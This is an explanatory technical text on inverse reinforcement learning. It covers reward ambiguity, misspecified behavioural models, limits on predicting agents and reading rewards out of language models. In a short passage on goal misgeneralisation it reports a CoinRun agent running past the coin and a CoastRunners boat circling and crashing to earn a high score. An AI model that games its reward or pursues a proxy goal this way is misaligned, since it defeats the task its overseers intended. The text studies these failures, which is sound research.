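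The method needs recordings labelled with the goal, so someone must already know what the agent was doing in them. It also can't recognise a goal outside its list. Elhadad and colleagues didn't test it in changed environments, where copied habits may no longer apply.

### Practising first, inferring later

Wantlin and colleagues combine goal exploration with goal inference. Their agent first practises reaching goals that it sets itself, without demonstrations or rewards. It estimates how densely its past states cover the space, picks the stored state where that density is lowest, and tries to reach it. To estimate how likely each action is to lead to the goal, the agent uses a contrastive method, which learns to distinguish states that followed an action from randomly chosen ones.

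Because the agent's goal is known for every practice run, these runs can serve as labelled examples for training a second network to infer the goal from the run. When a person or another agent later gives a single demonstration, this network infers the goal, and the agent uses the policy it has already practised to reach it. The computationally intensive planning takes place before the demonstration.

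Counting how long the demonstrator spends in each state would be a poor way to find the goal. Wantlin and colleagues point out that someone who flies for six hours to attend a three-hour wedding doesn't like flying twice as much as weddings. Their formula for the probability of a goal corrects for this:

$$P(g \mid \tau) \propto P(g)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t) - \log Z_g\Big)$$

The term $Z_g$ is, up to a constant that is the same for every goal, the average of $e^{\text{total reward}}$ over all possible trajectories. Suppose each hour spent on the goal earns a reward of 1, and every possible trip includes six hours of flying. If the goal is to fly, the total reward is 6 and $\log Z_g$ is also 6, so subtracting $\log Z_g$ from the total gives 0. If the goal is to attend the wedding, the observed trip's total reward is 3. Only one possible trip in thirty includes the wedding, so $\log Z_g$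 is about 0.5 and the difference is about 2.5. With equal priors, the wedding is therefore about 12 times as likely as flying to be the goal.

$Z_g$ is hard to compute in practice, so the second network learns to infer the goal without it. The network estimates the goal from each step of the demonstration separately, then combines the estimates. This worked better than giving it the whole trajectory at once, and it also lets the network estimate the goal from an unfinished demonstration. Wantlin and colleagues prove that the method finds the right distribution over goals if the policies are optimal. They also prove that an earlier method, which averages a representation of the states the expert visited, can imitate the wrong policy.

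In tests with simulated robots, their agent earned a larger share of the expert's reward than the earlier method did. Another baseline, which copied the action from the most similar state in the demonstration, earned less than 20% in the more complex environments. But in several of these tests the expert reached the goal and stayed there, which made the goal fairly easy to infer. A version that took the last state of the demonstration as the goal also scored well. The goal-reaching experts had also learned with the same kind of algorithm as the imitator, so the behavioural model was nearly correct from the start.

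Once the researchers had added speed and vertical position to the description of a goal, the agent could also imitate experts trying to run above a certain speed or jump to a certain height. An agent that practises only reaching positions cannot represent the goal of running fast.

### Learning subgoals from descriptions

Some demonstrations are hard to explain with one final state because they consist of several stages. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions*, pair each demonstration with a short description, such as "collect-wood then craft-boat". The descriptions don't define these terms or mark where one stage ends and the next begins. For each term, the system trains a classifier to detect when that subgoal is complete. It searches for the classifiers and the division into stages that make the demonstrator's actions look most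 efficient, under the same softmax assumption as in the fork example.

In a grid world where the agent makes tools and other objects, the subgoal-learning system completed 99.6% of tasks of familiar kinds and 97.8% of tasks that combined the steps in new ways. Maximum entropy IRL completed 36.5% and 1.8%, and behaviour cloning 11.2% and 0.8%. The subgoal system also had a search program and an explicit outline of each task's stages, so learning subgoals instead of rewards doesn't fully explain its lead.

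The system also records which subgoals usually come before others, so it can plan when given only the final goal. On the longest tasks, it examined 4,311 states to reach a 70% success rate, compared with 19,220 for a search without subgoals. When the researchers removed the information about order, the search did worse than the one without subgoals, probably because it wasted time on sequences that made no sense.

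## Why behaviour does not settle what the goal is

Inverse reinforcement learning always returns some reward function, even if the behaviour doesn't determine one. The result can be wrong because several reward functions produce the same behaviour, or because the observer has a mistaken model of how the agent makes choices. A more basic problem is that the observer may not know whether the agent is good at getting what it wants. More data helps with only some of these problems.

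### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a robot can travel from a start S to a goal G in two ways. Going through square A takes two steps, with a reward of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The direct path takes one step, with a reward of 0.8. Without a discount (γ = 1), the best route goes through A.

*Potential shaping* changes these rewards without changing the best route. It gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and replaces the reward $R$ for each step from $s$ to $s'$ with

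$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be 5 on A and 0 on S and G:

| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | 5 − 0 | 5 |
| A to G | 1 | 0 − 5 | −4 |
| S to G directly | 0.8 | 0 − 0 | 0.8 |

The route through A still has a total reward of 1, because the robot gains 5 when it enters A and loses 5 when it leaves. On any route from S to G, the potentials of the squares in between likewise cancel, so the totals don't change. We can't tell from the robot's choices which of the two reward functions it has, although the new one looks like the reward of a robot that wants to reach A and avoid G.

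Doubling every reward also leaves the ranking of routes the same. So does moving reward between an action's possible results, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. For example, if a robot's attempts to open a door succeed half the time, a reward of 1 for every attempt has the same average as a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure. Skalse and Abate (2023) call this kind of change redistribution. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, positive scaling and redistribution turns one into the other.

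Adding the same number to the reward at every step can change which path is best. For example, subtracting 1 from each step gives the route through A a total of −1 and the direct path −0.2, so the direct path becomes the best. Adding a constant is guaranteed to preserve the best path only if all runs have the same length or never end.

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than a perfect one. If a robot always goes through A, we can tell that this route is the best, but not whether the direct path is worth 0.8 or −100. Under the softmax model from the fork example, which Skalse and Abate call Boltzmann-rational, the robot sometimes takes the direct path, and how often it does indicates how much worse that path is. With unlimited data and the right behavioural model, we can infer the ranking of all policies from Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising agents. Optimal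 agents reveal at most which policies are best, and only if they sometimes take every action that ties for best.

### When the ambiguity matters

People often infer a reward so that they can reuse it under new conditions, where rewards that explain the same behaviour can make different actions best. These differences don't matter if the learner only has to act in the environment where the demonstrations took place, even if it starts from a different point.

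If the discount in the route example changes to 0.5, the original reward makes the route through A worth 0.5, so the direct path is better at 0.8. The shaped reward, which was neutral only for γ = 1, makes the route through A worth 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, so a robot that learned it would take the wrong route.

The two reward functions in the door example can lead to different behaviour if the transitions change. Suppose the robot could instead do something else with a reward of 1.5. While the door opens half the time, an attempt is worth 1 under both reward functions, so the robot would choose the alternative under either. If a repair makes the door open 90% of the time, an attempt is still worth 1 under the reward for trying but 1.8 under the reward for success, so only a robot with the second reward would try the door.

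According to Skalse and Abate, none of the three standard behavioural models can guarantee the correct optimal policies after an arbitrary change in the discount factor or the transitions, even if the model is correct and the data are unlimited. AIRL has a separate term for changes in expected future reward, which is meant to remove the part of the ambiguity about the reward that comes from shaping.

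### Ways to narrow down the reward

The changes that cause these errors can also help to prevent them. If an observer watches the robot at both discounts and sees it switch to the direct path at γ = 0.5, the observer can rule out the shaped reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that observing optimal behaviour under every possible transition rule determines the reward except for its scale and an added constant. For entropy-maximising agents, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity, as Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

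This remedy assumes that the agent has the same reward in every environment and that the observer knows each environment's transitions and discount. Nobody can set a person's discount rate, though an engineer can change the transitions a robot faces by rebuilding its maze.

Asking a question can be quicker. In the route example, the answer to "If you could stop on A, would you?" separates the two reward functions at once. In *cooperative IRL*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot act together and share the person's reward. Only the person knows what that reward is, and so has a reason to teach the robot. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes this line of work as choosing demonstrations for the information they give the learner instead of the reward they earn.

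On the six-square grid, a teacher might visit D as well as C to show that both squares give reward. A robot that treated this as ordinary behaviour could infer that D is the better square. Cooperative IRL therefore still needs a model of behaviour, but one that describes how people teach. It also assumes that people know their own reward, and asking them questions relies on accurate answers.

Another option is to keep a probability distribution over reward functions, as Bayesian IRL does. This doesn't resolve the ambiguity by itself, because if each observation is equally probable under two reward functions, their relative probability stays what it was in the prior. But it keeps the robot from choosing one arbitrarily and treating that choice as knowledge.

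The robot still needs a sensible rule for acting on that uncertainty. Suppose it considers the original and shaped rewards equally likely, and a new environment lets it end its run on A. Stopping there earns 0 under the original reward and 5 under the shaped one, while going on to G earns 1 under both. A robot that maximises the average reward stops at A, because 2.5 is more than 1, but one that maximises the worst-case reward goes on to G, because 1 is more than 0. Averaging gives more influence to the reward function with larger numbers, even though behaviour doesn't determine how large those numbers should be.

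### The wrong behavioural model

All these remedies assume that the observer knows how the agent's reward leads to its actions. To study what happens otherwise, Skalse and Abate write $f$ for the model the observer assumes and $g$ for the way the agent really behaves. Each takes a reward function and returns a policy. If the true reward is $R^*$, an algorithm with unlimited data ends up with a reward $R_H$ such that

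$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The mistake is harmless if $R_H$ has the same best policies as $R^*$ or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed agent | Harmless for the best policies | Harmless for the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No mistakes | Cannot identify the ranking, even without mistakes |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any agent whose most frequent actions are the best ones | A wrong β |
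| Entropy-maximising | Some mistakes, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

At the fork in the corridor, the Q-values of the two branches differ by 2. If the agent has β = 2 but the observer assumes β = 1, the observer infers a difference of 4. This error is harmless because it doubles the inferred difference at every choice, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Suppose someone takes the better option 60% of the time, however much is at stake. A Boltzmann observer wrongly infers that every choice matters equally, but still identifies the best policy for that environment. The same observer gets the best policy wrong for someone who wants to stop smoking but smokes nine days out of ten, because under the Boltzmann model the more frequent action is the better one.

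A supposedly rational agent can also violate the Boltzmann condition. Suppose an entropy-maximising agent chooses between a room with a reward of 1 and no further choices, and a room with ten doors and no reward. If the agent gives entropy a weight of 1, it values the ten-door room at log 10, or about 2.3, and goes there 79% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann condition holds would conclude that the ten-door room has the higher reward.

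### How a small mistake can produce a very different reward

A wrong discount or wrong transitions are more serious than a wrong β. Skalse and Abate (2023) showed that neither mistake is harmless under any of the standard models, but they expected a nearly correct discount to lead to similar best policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this is not guaranteed.

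Skalse and Abate measure how different two reward functions are by removing shaping and redistribution, then scaling both to the same length. They take half the distance between the results, which is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Any error in the observer's discount, however small, can bring this value to about 0.5. Skalse and Abate call that very large, and it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards.

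The shaping formula shows how this can happen. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.99 can't distinguish $R$ from $R + 0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so an algorithm may return either. If the agent's discount is really 0.98, the added part is

$$0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.98\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is shaping that doesn't change which behaviour is best under the agent's real discount, but the remainder can change it. If some state has a potential of 1,000, the inferred reward includes a false bonus of 10 for entering it, which could outweigh every real reward. Errors in the assumed transition probabilities have a similar effect. A reward of 1,000 for opening the door and −1,000 for failing averages zero if the door opens half the time, but 20 if it opens 51% of the time.

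Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter as much. An agent with β = 1 goes left 50.025% of the time if left is better by 0.001, and 49.975% of the time if right is better by 0.001. An observer would need millions of choices to distinguish these opposite preferences. Getting the preference wrong matters little for this agent, because it has so little at stake. But a very erratic agent with β = 0.001 and a difference of 1 would behave in exactly the same way, and for that agent the mistake could matter much more.

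These are worst cases. An algorithm that penalises large rewards, as Ng and Russell's did, is unlikely to return a function with a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions may avoid some of the problems. For instance, a wrong discount doesn't change the best policy if only one transition has any reward. But the functions that remain have to include the true reward, which the observer doesn't know.

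Experiments are somewhat more encouraging. According to Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors, but that more accurate models reduce them. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they do not establish how large the error usually is.

People's discounting is a particular difficulty because it doesn't seem to follow the usual formula, which has a constant discount factor. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a person might value a reward $t$ days away at $1/(1+t)$ of its size. Offered £10 today or £15 tomorrow, they value the £15 at £7.50 and take the £10. If the same amounts are ten and eleven days away, they value them at about £0.91 and £1.25 and prefer the £15. No constant discount factor fits both choices with these rewards, so an observer who assumes one might conclude that the person's goals have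 changed.

Modelling an agent's non-exponential discounting explicitly doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that IRL generally can't learn enough about such an agent's reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

### Learning biases from known goals

If researchers know what people want in some situations, they can learn how those people's goals shape their behaviour and use that to interpret new behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by training a network to predict behaviour from known rewards, then searching for the reward that best explained new behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that the approach ran into significant practical problems.

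Schwarzer and colleagues skip the behavioural model and train networks to predict reward directly from behaviour. One network turns a set of recordings into a summary of the task. Another uses that summary to predict the reward of a given state. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and known rewards. The states with known rewards needn't appear in the recordings, so researchers can choose states that a robot will need to evaluate later.

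The recordings don't have to show anyone doing the task well. A gesture can be enough to infer a goal if people with that goal tend to make it. Schwarzer and colleagues report that the method achieved nearly the highest possible performance on an earlier test with flawed demonstrators. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as was possible from the demonstrations. Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, the method approaches the best possible prediction as the amount of data grows.

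The best possible prediction can still be uncertain. If half the people who point at a kitchen want tea and half want coffee, the prediction with the smallest squared error gives each drink a reward of 0.5.

The method needs training data with known rewards, and the behaviour it later interprets has to come from the same kind of people acting in the same kind of way. Researchers can meet the first condition by telling participants to move a block to a marked spot. The condition is much harder to meet for someone's career choices or political values, because nobody knows the correct rewards to train on.

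### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could learn without any assumptions about rationality. They suppose that the observer already knows the environment and exactly what a person would do in every state. Their formal description of the person has two parts, a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's skill, habits and biases. If the person's policy is $\pi$, the observer has to find a pair with

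$$p(R) = \pi$$

There are always many such pairs. For the robot that goes right from A on the six-square grid, at least four fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises total discounted reward | 10 on C, 2 on D |
| Minimises total discounted reward | −10 on C, −2 on D |
| Follows a fixed policy and ignores the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the robot takes, 0 for any other |

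The second row is an example of the general fact that a perfect maximiser of $R$ acts exactly like a perfect minimiser of $-R$. Observing the robot in more environments doesn't help tell them apart, since both would make the same choices in every environment. Any reward function fits the behaviour if the observer can assume any planner.

An assistant that acts on the wrong reward could do great harm. Suppose it must choose between two options, the first worth 1 and the second −1 under $R$, with the values swapped under $-R$. Whichever it picks, it may score 2 less than the best option. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1 under either reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related theorem that no policy can guarantee less than half of the worst possible loss when the reward could be anything.

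### Does simplicity select the right pair?

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't help identify an agent's goal. They measure the simplicity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any pair that fits also yields the person's policy, because a program can run the planner on the reward. A fitting pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
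2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into the "fixed policy" or "immediate reward" pair from the table. These useless pairs are therefore nearly as simple as any fitting pair can be.
3. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so the opposite of the right pair is about as simple as the right pair.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably much more complex than the useless ones.

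Armstrong and Mindermann present step 4 as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. They support it with examples of human bias. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A description of the policy only has to include what people pay, while a description of a reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price comes from preference and how much from bias. Judgements about rationality also differ between cultures, and people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

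These examples suggest that a reasonable pair is complex, but it could still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward, a program describing them might be the shortest one that generates the person's policy. The useless pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain that policy plus some extra instructions. Steps 1 to 3 are compatible with this. Even a small difference in length can be decisive, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each additional bit, so twenty extra bits make a pair about a million times less likely.

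We can rely on this reply only so far, because it depends on the choice of programming language. The minimiser needs extra instructions in a language with a short command for maximising, and the reverse is true in a language with a short command for minimising. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that complexity depends on the language and limit their claims to "reasonable" languages. But it would be odd if our choice of programming language decided whether someone loves or hates music. The brain may also not divide neatly into a planner and a reward, in which case we couldn't tell even from its shortest description which parts to count as goals and which as errors.

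So simplicity alone can't guarantee the right pair, although the argument doesn't prove that the simplest pair is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer also needs *normative assumptions*, which don't come from observation, about what counts as a plausible goal or roughly rational behaviour. They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

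Fairly weak assumptions remove much of the ambiguity about the robot's goal on the grid. If the robot does better than chance by its own reward, it isn't a minimiser. If the reward depends on the squares it reaches and not on its moves, the "immediate reward" pair no longer fits. Training on known goals also relies on a normative assumption, since a researcher who tells someone to move a block and records that as the person's goal assumes that the person is trying to move it.

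### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Even a perfectly rational agent with a known goal can be unpredictable if the observer doesn't know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much such an agent's past behaviour narrows down what it might do under new conditions. The paper assumes that the agent maximises expected reward according to its world model, which correctly predicts the results of its actions in the original environment.

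In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The goal is to make patients healthy, and blood pressure affects the result. These are the results in the original environment:

| Patients | Share | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 40% | Half of them | All of them |
| Other patients | 60% | One third of them | One third of them |

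Treatment 1 is better, with 60% of all patients healthy compared with 40%. Suppose the system now has to treat people who also take a drug that sets everyone's blood-pressure variable to its high value. The data show how people who already had that value respond, but not how the other 60% would respond if the drug gave it to them.

Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the original data equally well. In one, treatment 1 would make 80% of patients healthy under the new conditions and treatment 0 would make 20% healthy. In the other, treatment 1 would make 40% healthy and treatment 0 would make 80% healthy. The observer doesn't know which model the system has, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

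The data still limit how large or small treatment 1's advantage can be. Patients who already had the high value contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to it. The other patients could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6, so the total advantage lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If 80% of patients had originally had the high value, with the same success rates, the known contribution would be 0.4 and the unknown part at most 0.2 either way. The advantage would then be positive, so an observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose treatment 0.

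Past behaviour is therefore most informative when the new conditions were already common before the change. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can exclude an action after this kind of change, and show that data from several environments give tighter limits. But if the observer and the agent know only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer cannot exclude any action based on past behaviour.

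Richens and colleagues' method for recovering transition probabilities avoids part of this problem because the observer gives the agent specially chosen goals. An observer who only watches the agent pursue one goal learns much less about its world model.

### Two goals that agree throughout training

The uncertainty increases if the agent may also have learned the wrong goal. Bellot and colleagues consider a version of the medical system that pursues its own measure of health instead of the intended one. If at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the intended measure are also healthy by the system's measure, the guaranteed lower limit on treatment 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nothing is known about how the two measures are related, the limit falls to −1 and the data give no information about which treatment the system would choose.

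*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent learns a goal that leads to the same actions as the intended goal during training but different actions elsewhere. Suppose a robot trains on grids where the rewarded square is always in the top right corner. "Reach the rewarded square" and "reach the top right corner" then produce the same moves and earn the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't favour either goal, and an observer can't tell from the training runs which one the robot has learned. If someone moves the reward to square F, a robot with the first goal will go there, while a robot with the second will still go to the corner.

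Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent could still avoid obstacles and finish the level.

A wrong reward function causes a different failure. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that went round in circles, crashing, because this earned a high score. That agent did what its training had rewarded, whereas the CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to pursue something else that had always come with it.

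Developers can reduce goal misgeneralisation by training the agent in situations where the possible goals require different actions, such as grids where the reward moves. This works only for goals that lead to different actions in the new situations. If the reward square is always red, moving it won't show whether the robot is looking for the reward or the colour red.

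## Inverse reinforcement learning applied to language models

An observer who wants to infer a language model's reward has some advantages over one who watches a robot or a person. The observer knows the transitions exactly and usually has no discount to guess. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can read its policy directly instead of estimating it from a few recordings. Researchers can also train a model on a reward they know and check whether an algorithm recovers it. However, many rewards still fit the same policy, and the observer still needs a behavioural model.

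### Next-token training as offline inverse reinforcement learning

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that every model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, and that an offline form of IRL would learn the same one from the same text. They also argue that next-token prediction and this form of IRL have the same solution as training problems. The reward has the same form as the one Blondel and colleagues give for any next-token model.

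The derivation starts from maximum entropy IRL. Let $s_h$ be the context before token $h$ of a text, $a_h$ the token itself and $H$ the number of tokens. The aim is to find a reward $r$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_1)\big]$$

The first term is the expert's average total reward. The second is the best combination of reward and variety that any policy could achieve from the prompt, with a number α setting how much variety counts. In terms of soft Q-values, $V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}$. Four steps turn this into next-token training:

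1. Write the reward in terms of Q-values, as $r(s_h,a_h) = Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1})$.
2. Write the prompt's value as a sum of differences along the expert's text, $V(s_1) = \sum_h [V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})]$. The intermediate values cancel, and the value after the last token is zero.
3. Substitute both into the objective. The $V(s_{h+1})$ terms cancel, which leaves $\sum_h [Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_h)]$.
4. Each term of this sum equals α times the log-probability of $a_h$ under a softmax of $Q/\alpha$.

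The IRL problem is to find the Q-values that give the recorded tokens the highest total log-probability. Next-token training maximizes the same quantity, so the trained model's raw scores, multiplied by α, are a solution. A real network only approximates the maximum, so it solves both problems approximately.

The reward for a token is therefore

$$\hat r(s,a) = \alpha \log \hat p(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

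where $\hat p$ is the model's probability and $s'$ is the context with $a$ added. Over a full answer the values cancel again:

$$\hat R(\text{answer}) = \alpha \log \hat p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt})$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

The equivalence depends on the form of IRL. Inverse soft Q-learning includes a function φ that discourages extreme rewards. Li and colleagues leave φ out, which reduces the method to behaviour cloning. Their proof is correct, but it shows equally that language models contain rewards and that this version of IRL adds nothing to cloning.

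### A reward for being typical

The formula assigns higher rewards to more probable answers to a prompt. If 70% of the answers to a question in the training text repeat a popular mistake and 30% are right, a good predictor learns those proportions, and the mistake's reward is higher than the right answer's by α log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85α.

The rewards of single tokens mean even less, because next-token training doesn't determine them. Adding the same number to all the scores in one context leaves the probabilities there unchanged but changes $V$ for that context. An example is the model that starts with "yes" with probability 0.6 and then chooses between two equally likely continuations, with α equal to 1 and $V$ initially zero in every context.

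| Scores in the context after "yes" | Reward for "yes" | Reward for the next token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.51 | −0.69 | −1.20 |
| All raised by 3 | −3.51 | 2.31 | −1.20 |

The two models write the same text with the same probabilities. Yet the second set of rewards seems to show a model whose goal is to avoid "yes" and reach whatever comes next. This is potential shaping again, with $V$ as the potential.

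The behavioural model is also hard to believe. It treats the training text as the work of one expert with one reward, who departs from the best text only for variety. If half the reviews of a film praise it and half condemn it, the inferred reward describes a single critic who is indifferent between praise and condemnation, although no such critic wrote any of the reviews.

Li and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the expert's true reward this way, even with complete knowledge of the expert's policy. But they prove that comparisons between two answers will be nearly right if the model's probabilities are close enough to the expert's. If ε is the largest gap between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities for any token in any context, and answers are H tokens long, the predicted chance that one answer beats another is off by at most αHε/2. For 1,000-token answers with α = 1,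 guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires ε to be below 0.0002.

### Using the built-in reward to judge answers

In practice the built-in reward does better than this theory would suggest. Li and colleagues used it to choose the better of two answers on RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models. They took the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with rewards that other developers had trained on preference data, and with simply asking the same Qwen model whether an answer was good. These are accuracies in percent, where guessing would score 50 on each pair:

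| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B (trained) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Asking the model "yes or no" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

The built-in reward narrowly ranks first because of its results on chat. It scores lower than both trained rewards on maths and code, where a typical answer can still be wrong. On the benchmark's hardest pairs it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

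Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also an awkward model for testing a claim about next-token prediction. After next-token training, Alibaba trained it on preferences between answers, so its probabilities already reflect judgements of quality. The test can't distinguish between what the model learned from ordinary text and what it learned from those preferences.

To compute the scores, Li and colleagues multiplied each token's reward by a weight that shrinks with its position, instead of using the plain sum in the formula. For RM-Bench the weight fell by 7% per token until it reached 3%, so every token after about the fiftieth counted 3% as much as the first. The plain sum's flaw is that it tends to favor short answers, because each extra token lowers an answer's probability. But with these weights the values no longer cancel, so the ranking depends partly on the arbitrary numbers in the table about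 "yes".

### Training a model on its own reward

*Generalist Reward Models* claims that a model improves if developers train it on the reward they extract from it. The proof limits how far the original and trained models can fall short of the expert's reward. For the original model, the limit is proportional to $H^2\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the answer's length in tokens, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. For the trained model, the limit is proportional to $H\varepsilon$. With α = 1 and ε = 0.001, the limits for a 100-token answer are about 7.1 for the original model and 0.2 for the trained one, out of a possible reward of 100. For 1,000 tokens, they are about 708 and 2, out of 1,000.

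Li and colleagues describe this as the first theoretical proof that reinforcement learning works for language models, but it compares upper limits on two models' errors, and the model with the smaller limit doesn't necessarily have the smaller error. The limits can also easily be too large to be informative. If the expert would write a rare token once in a million times and the model once in ten million, ε is at least 2.3, and the smaller limit for 100 tokens is 460, more than four times the total reward available.

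The proof also assumes perfect optimisation of the built-in reward, with no bonus for variety. The resulting model always writes the most probable answer. This is an improvement if the expert gave other answers only for variety, but if those answers came from people who disagreed, the training removes the minority's answers. Li and colleagues point out that repeating the process doesn't help, because the new model is already optimal for its own reward.

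After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with this method on a set of maths problems, its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gain was 10.7 points on one benchmark and 1.4 on another. In one example, the original model started writing Python code and made up the code's output, while the trained model solved the problem concisely.

The experiment has no control, such as training with a meaningless reward or making the original model choose more probable tokens. A control is especially important for this model because *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved considerably on maths even when the rewards were random. Another doubt is that the token weights here fell by 5% per token with no minimum, which puts 95% of the total weight on the first 60 tokens. Such a reward can teach a model to begin in a familiar way, but it barely depends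 on whether the final answer is correct.

An earlier line of work kept the φ term. In 2024, Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned language models on example answers with a form of inverse soft Q-learning. Each implied reward is a token's score minus the value of the next context, so the penalty on large rewards links the scores in one context to those in the next, which ordinary next-token training never does. They reported good task performance with more varied outputs than ordinary fine-tuning gave. This approach uses IRL to imitate better, which doesn't require the inferred reward to be anybody's goal.

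### Rewards for reasoning steps

Developers want to reward individual steps of a solution, because a score for the final answer gives equal credit to every step, including a wrong one that happened not to harm the answer. *rePIRL* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn such step rewards. The built-in reward also assigns a number to every token, but next-token training leaves those numbers undetermined, so they are not a reliable source of step rewards.

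Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, accept the equivalence with IRL but object that the built-in reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it follows logically. Their method has the model write several solutions to a problem and keeps those that pass a check at the end. It then combines the model's scores on these solutions into a consensus about the next token. The reward for a token becomes

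$$\alpha \log p(a \mid s) + \beta\,\big[D(s) - \gamma D(s')\big]$$

where $D(s)$ is the divergence between the current policy and the consensus in context $s$, and γ is a discount. A step earns extra if it brings the policy closer to the consensus. The undetermined values $V$ have dropped out, which removes one of the problems with single-token rewards.

The correction has the form of potential shaping, and Chen and colleagues present a proof that it leaves the best policies unchanged. So if the most probable answer is wrong under the original reward, the correction alone can't make the right answer best, though it may help the model learn faster. The information about correctness has to come from the check that selects the solutions and from a separate loss term that pulls the model towards the consensus. Chen and colleagues report that LC-ERD improved reasoning accuracy by 8.5% to 14.2%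 over standard built-in rewards. That supports their criticism of the plain reward, but the improved version no longer relies only on what the model learned from predicting text.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A second way to read out a reward needs two models, one from before reward training and one from after it. The solution of the usual reward-training objective, solved for the reward, is

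$$R(y) = \beta \log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

where $p_0$ and $p$ are the probabilities before and after training, and $Z$ depends only on the prompt. Dividing by $p_0$ removes whatever made an answer common in the first place, so a popular mistake gets no credit for its popularity.

In the earlier example, two plans had rewards of 1 and 0, and training with β = 0.25 raised the first plan's probability from 0.1 to about 0.86. The formula without its last term gives 0.25 × log(0.86/0.1), or about 0.54, for the first plan and 0.25 × log(0.14/0.9), or about −0.46, for the second. The difference is 1, which matches the difference between the original rewards. Nobody can tell from the two models that those rewards were 1 and 0, because the omitted term depends on the prompt.

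The formula is exact only if training reached its optimum. If training had stopped when the first plan's probability was 0.5, the formula would give a difference of about 0.55. For a single pair of plans, this error looks like a change of scale, but its size can vary from prompt to prompt because training progresses unevenly. The ratio can also be computed for any two models, even if the second is just the first with random noise added to its parameters. To call the ratio a reward, the observer has to know that reward training caused the change between the models.

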